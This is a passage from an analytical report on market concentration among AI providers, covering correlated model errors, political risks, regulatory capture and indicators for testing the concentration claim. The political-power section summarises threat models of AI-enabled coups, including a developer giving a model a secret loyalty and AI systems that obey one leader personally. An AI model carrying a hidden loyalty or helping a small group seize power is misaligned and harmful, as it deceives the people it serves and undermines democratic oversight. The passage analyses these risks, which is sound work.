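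Even partial overlap between services causes most of the harm that complete overlap would. If the three services have separate models but share a cloud company that is down 0.2 per cent of the time, the hospital loses all of them for at least 17 hours a year. Many applications depend on the same few models and clouds, so the number of brands a customer can choose from is a poor measure of safety.

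Unlike an outage, a shared mistake may go unnoticed, and it can do harm even when the shared system is better than what it replaced. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved the second point for a simple model of a job market in which two firms each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm's, which is more accurate but the same for both firms. Under fairly general conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters and that both firms would choose to use, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

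A small example shows how this happens. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. A recruiter ranks them correctly 50 per cent of the time and the algorithm does so 53 per cent of the time. Otherwise, each ranks them at random. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 1.271 | 1.262 |
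| The algorithm | 1.295 | 1.265 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up with 1.265 instead of 1.271. When the shared list is wrong, the firm that hires second still has to choose from it, whereas a second recruiter might have spotted the strong candidate the first one missed.

The loss in this example is only half a per cent, and it disappears if the algorithm is right more than about 54 per cent of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm, but gives little indication of how much. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there does not seem grave.

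#### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using several providers protects against shared mistakes only if their models go wrong on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors but share more of those that remain.

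Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the lost variety. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of nine models, with an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors had been independent.

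Larger groups do not solve the problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, about twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Seventeen is a small number, and a few mistakes in the official answers would produce the same pattern.

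Taking a vote among models can even be less accurate than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. The models still differed enough that at least one was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a user who didn't already know the answer could not tell which one to believe.

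Some models do fail independently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's errors and Gemini's, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with each other. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between versions of Claude and Gemini when they forecast real events. How much independence a user gains by consulting a second provider can therefore depend on the kind of task.

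Most of these tests offer only a few possible answers, which makes coincidences likelier than they are for, say, invented quotations.

#### What more providers would change

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with up to 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people independently and at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would be rejected by all 20. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent were. If all of them used the same model, the figure would be 75 per cent, because every employer would interview the same people. Having many models therefore prevented most of the blanket rejections but left far more than independent decisions would have. (Some of the 20 per cent may simply have been unqualified.)

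Kim and colleagues also mention a counter-argument by Peng and Garg. Employers that all want the same applicants still have to fill their other jobs, so about as many people get hired, and applicants with several offers can choose the job they prefer. Applicants may gain on average, but that doesn't help someone whom every employer rejects for the same bad reason.

A second provider protects a hospital or ministry well against an outage or a cut-off, if it does not depend on the same cloud as the first. It protects less well against wrong answers, for which a person or a reliable database may be a better check. Breaking up a dominant provider would have the same limits, since its successors might still make many of the same mistakes.

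### Political power

Leaders need other people to carry out their decisions, and those people can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament overturned it within hours, helped by soldiers' reluctance to carry out orders. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader who controlled it would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

Korinek and Vipra argue that a concentrated market for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform any cognitive task a human can, would probably give whoever controlled the AI unprecedented power, extending well beyond the economy into politics. They describe such AI as speculative but worth preparing for.

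In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at a developer could give a model a secret loyalty, which it would keep when an army or a ministry later used it. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

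The argument holds only if AI can replace the people whose refusal would matter, a small group controls that AI, and nobody else can stop the group. Armies and ministries still depend on people, so the danger lies mostly in the future. But partial replacement could matter sooner, because a leader who needs 50 willing programmers instead of 5,000 can choose them for their loyalty.

Elon Musk controls xAI alone, while control of Anthropic is divided in an unusual way. After Anthropic's shares go on sale, a company owned by its seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But a separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders could therefore keep control of the board only if the trustees allowed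 it. How well this arrangement works in a crisis depends on whether the trustees know what Anthropic is doing and are willing to act.

Competition between companies is a more familiar protection. A group that tried to use one company's AI to take power would face opponents with AI from other companies. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the group has about three months before anyone can match its AI, and it would have to do most of the work of taking over a country in that time. The protection weakens if the leading company's AI speeds up that company's research and widens the gap.

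Courts and institutions can also resist. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic kept its restrictions and won in one of the two courts that heard the case. Private providers and governments can thus restrain each other.

These protections work best when providers and governments have different interests. If one government could direct every leading provider, competition between the companies would do little to limit that government's power. Five companies that one government can direct may be more dangerous than two that would refuse the same orders, so the political argument is more about who controls the providers than about market share. Rival blocs would make it harder for one state to dominate the world, but each government could still use its own providers against its own citizens.

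### Whether fewer providers would be safer

Korinek and Vipra also see a possible conflict between competition and safety. Developers under pressure from rivals may cut corners on safety research. Open-weight releases increase competition, but would no longer be acceptable if the models posed severe risks. They argue that governments might have to give up some of the benefits of competition if the dangers became serious enough.

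The simplest argument for having few providers is that fewer companies could cause a disaster. Suppose that each developer of very powerful AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing one in a given year. With 20 developers, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 per cent. With three, it is 6 per cent. Regulators could also inspect three companies more thoroughly than 20, and a company without close rivals could more easily delay a model that had failed a test.

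This calculation assumes that the risk per developer stays the same. If three close rivals rushed so much that each ran a 13 per cent risk, the total would be 34 per cent, slightly worse than with 20 careful developers. The number of developers may therefore matter less than how closely matched they are and how much the winner stands to gain.

A few firms can still race one another. In November 2024, each of the four top-ranked developers had released or updated its best model within the previous three months. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 seven times in under 20 months, and Korinek and Vipra note that it repeatedly did so shortly after a rival took first place on a leaderboard. These were ordinary product updates, so they are evidence of a race for customers but do not show that OpenAI skipped safety tests.

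Large financial commitments add to the pressure to release models quickly. A company that has promised to spend $895 billion needs revenue from new models, whether it has two competitors or 20. Higher profits would let a provider pay for more safety work but would not oblige it to. A monopolist would have less reason to rush, but it would also be less afraid of losing customers after an accident.

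#### Who would oversee the overseers

Fewer providers would be safer only if someone supervised them well. A regulator can come to serve the industry it is supposed to control, which economists call regulatory capture. The OECD warns that dominant firms operating in several layers could shape the rules through lobbying and undue influence. A regulator with only three companies to supervise would also depend on them for much of its information, and its staff would have few other potential employers in the field.

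There are already hints of this in the United States, where lobbying reportedly shortened the government's review of new models and mostly large companies saw its unpublished framework. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reported that Federal Reserve economists estimate AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to American growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 per cent. That is about a third of the growth, so the government also has an economic reason to hesitate before interrupting the industry.

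Measures that make AI providers easier to supervise for safety may also make them easier to misuse, because the government supervising them can itself be a source of danger. A government dealing with only two or three providers could press each of them harder to drop restrictions like Anthropic's. A company that refused would have fewer rivals to share the pressure, although the government would also have fewer alternative suppliers.

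Governments could try to get the advantages of both concentration and competition by supervising the few developers that can afford to train frontier models, while leaving hosting and applications open to competition. Courts and legislatures could supervise the regulators. This would work only while the most dangerous abilities were confined to the supervised developers' models. In the past, open-weight models have caught up with frontier models within months, so regulators would have to decide quickly which abilities were too dangerous for anyone to release.

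## Observations that would confirm or refute the claim

Much of the evidence about AI provision fits several futures equally well. An observation helps decide between them only if it is much more likely under one than another. Outsiders also need to be able to measure it, and it should be hard for companies and governments to improve the result without changing anything important.

### How much one observation should count

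Suppose someone gives the claim a 40 per cent chance of being true and then observes something that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

The old odds are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Multiplying by three gives 2 to 1, so the claim now has a 67 per cent chance. An observation that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false would leave the chance at 40 per cent, however striking it looked.

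Another observation of the same strength would raise the chance to 86 per cent, but only if it were independent of the earlier one. Rises in Anthropic's revenue share and in its number of business customers have largely the same cause, so counting both in full would exaggerate the evidence. The claim is also easier to refute than to confirm, because it fails if any one of its four premises is false.

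Public benchmarks can mislead because they are easy to game. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on the public ones, but eight to ten months behind on those whose questions developers could not see. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which may explain part of the difference. Private tests are harder to game, but outsiders cannot check whether the questions are good.

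### Eleven indicators

Several organisations regularly publish figures that could help test the claim. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) measures how many chatbot apps Americans use. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* uses payment records from American businesses that manage their spending through Ramp.

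No authority has set thresholds for the claim, so those in the table are proposals. A result should count only if two readings, a year apart, pass the same threshold. Readings between the two thresholds are inconclusive.

| Premise | Indicator | Data source | Latest reading | Proposed confirming threshold | Proposed refuting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few providers supply most AI | Top three providers' share of generative-AI revenue | You and Bye | Roughly 53–60% for the top two alone (mid-2026) | Above 75% | Below 50% |
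| | Share of chatbot visits in third countries held by one country's companies | Momentic | 98% American in Brazil and Indonesia (September 2026) | Above 80% in most countries | Below 50% in most countries |
| | Firms at the price-quality frontier | OECD | 8, up from 2 three years earlier (April 2026) | 3 or fewer | A newcomer also wins 5% of revenue |
| Each answers to a government or a few owners | Government orders that cut off access | Official letters and court filings | One, for 18 days, with allies included (June 2026) | Another that includes allies and lasts over 30 days | None by 2030, and a law guaranteeing allies access |
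| | Gap between Chinese and American models on political questions | NIST's tests | About 2–3 points in English and 9–10 in Chinese (September 2025) | At least 10 points in English | Under 2 points in both languages |
| People reach news, messages and purchases through them | People whose main source of news is AI | Reuters Institute survey | 1% (2026) | Above 20% | Below 5% in 2030 |
| | Platforms that block rival agents | Company terms and court rulings | Amazon blocks Muse; an EU order keeps WhatsApp open to rivals | Most large platforms admit only their own or a partner's agent | Most admit any agent a user chooses |
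| Leaving is costly | People who use only one chatbot app | Apptopia | 86% in the United States (second quarter of 2026) | Above 90% | Below 60% |
| | Businesses that cancel a provider each month | Ramp | About 4% (January 2026) | Below 1% | Above 3% |
| | Open-weight lag | Epoch AI | 4 months overall (May 2026); 6–7 in cybersecurity (October 2026) | Over 12 months | Under 3 months |
| | Public cloud and AI contracts moved to domestic providers | No regular source | Unknown | Under 5% by value in 2030 | Over 25% by value in 2030 |

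### Revenue, countries and newcomers

The revenue threshold comes from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Three equal firms with 75 per cent of revenue between them would contribute 1,875 points to the index, which exceeds the American threshold of 1,800 even before other firms are counted. Three firms with less than 50 per cent of revenue between them would not supply "most" AI in the ordinary sense of the word.

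OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $105 billion a year by August 2026. You and Bye cite estimates for all generative AI of $175 billion in June and nearly $200 billion by late August, which puts the two companies' share at 53 to 60 per cent. The 60 per cent figure is probably too high because it divides August revenue by a June total.

Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently when a customer buys through a cloud company. Anthropic counts the whole payment, while OpenAI counts only what the cloud company passes on. If the cloud company kept $30 of a $100 payment, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI $70 for the same sale. A tracker that corrected for this would be more useful than one that updated more often.

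The country indicator applies to third countries such as Brazil, because American companies are expected to lead at home. If one government cut off suppliers with 80 per cent of a country's use, the remaining suppliers would have to serve five times as many people. American chatbots have already passed the 80 per cent threshold in nearly all third countries with published figures. Revenue is similarly concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A high share is consistent with both versions of the claim, single-government supply and rival blocs. The pattern across countries helps to distinguish between them.

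A new frontier developer does little to reduce concentration unless it also wins customers. According to You and Bye, every company that mainly develops models, apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, was earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026. That is under 1 per cent of the market. A newcomer would need almost $9 billion a year to reach 5 per cent, so passing that threshold would be a real change.

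### Orders and answers

An order that cuts off access is stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose a government able to direct its providers has a 50 per cent chance of issuing such an order within three years, and a government without that ability has a 5 per cent chance. An order would multiply the odds that the government has this ability by ten, raising a 40 per cent belief to 87 per cent. Three years without an order would lower it only to 26 per cent. Because providers may do what officials want without an order, the refuting threshold also requires a law.

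Whether orders exempt allies also helps distinguish the two versions. Orders that exempt allies and exclude rivals fit a world of blocs, while an order like that of June 2026 treats all foreign customers alike.

The test on political questions needs equal numbers of questions that embarrass each government, in the same languages. The American agency's published tests cover Chinese state narratives, so they could not detect a model that repeated American ones. The proposed 10-point threshold is roughly equal to the gap that already exists in Chinese. It applies to English because a gap in English would affect far more people outside China.

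Even a wide gap between the answers of models from different countries could come from training text or the opinions of a company's staff. Timing would be better evidence. If a government reversed its position on a dispute and the answers of its country's models changed to match within weeks, while other models' answers did not, shared opinions would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could prepare to detect such a change by asking the same services the same questions every month and keeping the answers.

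### News, shops and messaging apps

The news indicator tracks people's main source of news because occasional use can grow without reliance. A service that was the main source for a fifth of adults could plausibly affect a close election. Current users mostly still get information in other ways too. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT's shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reported a 95 per cent overlap between ChatGPT's users and Google's, unchanged since September 2025. But someone who uses both may still get AI answers from both, because Google shows AI summaries.

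Amazon's block on Muse would support the claim if Amazon then steered shoppers to its own agent, and would count against it if people went on shopping as before. The threshold therefore depends on which agents a platform admits, and the number of blocks alone is weak evidence.

### Staying, leaving and moving to something else

Apptopia's figure of 86 per cent counts only apps opened at least five times in a month. An earlier count, which included apps opened once, showed much more use of several chatbots. Surveys also suggest that people use more than one. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* found that 60 per cent of AI users turn to ChatGPT for shopping and 57 per cent to Gemini, and concluded that people switch by task. Measured use deserves more weight than self-reports.

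However, using only one chatbot does not prove that leaving is hard. Apptopia thinks most people see no need for two because the products are so similar, which would make leaving easy. People's behaviour after trying a rival is better evidence. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 per cent less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. In the other three pairings that Apptopia examined, people spent more time with their old chatbot after trying a new one.

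A rarer test came in early 2026, when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and made a deal with OpenAI. ChatGPT's daily uninstall rate tripled, and Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States and Canada, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. Claude's web visits rose from 290 million in February to 614 million in March. Some people therefore do leave a provider over its ties to a government, although Anthropic had also been advertising heavily. Since July 2025, ChatGPT's monthly visits have never fallen more than about 13 per cent below their peak, so most of its users stayed.

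Businesses seem freer to leave a provider. If 4 per cent of customers cancel each month, about 39 per cent leave within a year, compared with 11 per cent at 1 per cent a month, the proposed threshold for confirming the claim. Some of those who cancel may be dropping a second supplier or giving up on AI rather than switching. In January 2026, 16 per cent of the businesses on Ramp paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8 per cent a year earlier, and about 79 per cent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Ramp suggests that these firms may be trying out a second supplier before choosing one. If so, a fall in the 79 per cent figure would be an early sign of consolidation.

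Three months is a natural lower threshold for the open-weight lag because most heavily used models stay current for about that long. A lag of a year would make moving to an open model a serious sacrifice. Current estimates fall between these thresholds but depend on the task. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate of four to seven months for cybersecurity. FutureSearch cites an American government estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

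Public contracts will be a slow test of the claim, because the EU's proposed cloud law would still be taking effect in 2029. The law's critics estimate that American companies could still meet its requirements for most public activities. If so, moving a quarter of public contracts would mean that governments had replaced foreign suppliers almost everywhere the law might push them to. That would be evidence against the claim, because it would show that governments could afford to leave those suppliers, but also evidence for it, because some of the new providers might be close to their own governments.

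### Indicators that mislead

The number of models on offer rises in both competitive and concentrated markets, since releasing a model costs far less than winning customers for it. The Information, a technology news site, tracks 34 AI startups whose combined revenue reached nearly $80 billion, as The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* recounts. OpenAI and Anthropic took 89 per cent of it. Their share had grown by 4.5 percentage points in six months, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. (The group leaves out Google and other large companies, so 89 per cent is not a share of the whole market.)

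Falling prices are almost as uninformative, because they could result from lasting competition, cheaper chips, or a price war that ends with one survivor. The average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 about six months later, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Yet Anthropic widened its lead over OpenAI that August in the share of businesses that pay for each. An average price also falls when customers choose cheaper models, even if no provider has changed its prices, and Ramp found companies restricting the use of the most expensive models.

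A data centre's location is weak evidence of who controls it. If Microsoft owns a data centre in Frankfurt that runs OpenAI's models, an American order could stop the service without any action at the site. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore records which companies own the chips rather than where the chips are. Ownership is also incomplete evidence of control, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use.

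### Existing forecasts

In October 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus (2025) showed a 6 per cent chance that a single AI company would dominate the world economy five years after artificial general intelligence arrives. This is evidence against an extreme monopoly, but the claim would also hold if three or four companies were dominant.

Other Metaculus questions are about growth. *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025) had a forecast of 82.5 per cent for 2027, from only two forecasters. In March 2025, nine forecasters answering an older question, *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), expected annualised revenue of $17.5 billion at the end of that year. OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached about $30 billion, above the top of the forecasters' middle range. The forecasters underestimated the size of the market, and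 they could have made the same error whatever each company's share was.

Forecasts about open-weight models vary more. Manifold's *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?*, a thinly traded prediction market, put the chance at 75 per cent, although a commenter pointed out that the gap was already shorter than a year. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend on one benchmark and predicted, half in jest, that the gap would close on 3 December 2026. It warned that other benchmarks might give different results, and in October 2026 Epoch AI still measured a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

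State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese developer will overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. It cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that the performance gap between the two countries had effectively closed. A new leader on a leaderboard would still be weak evidence that people had switched to another company's chatbot.

None of these forecasts covers the three largest providers' future share of revenue. Forecasting whether that share will exceed 75 per cent in 2029 would test the claim more directly, provided that forecasters agreed beforehand whose revenue estimates to use.
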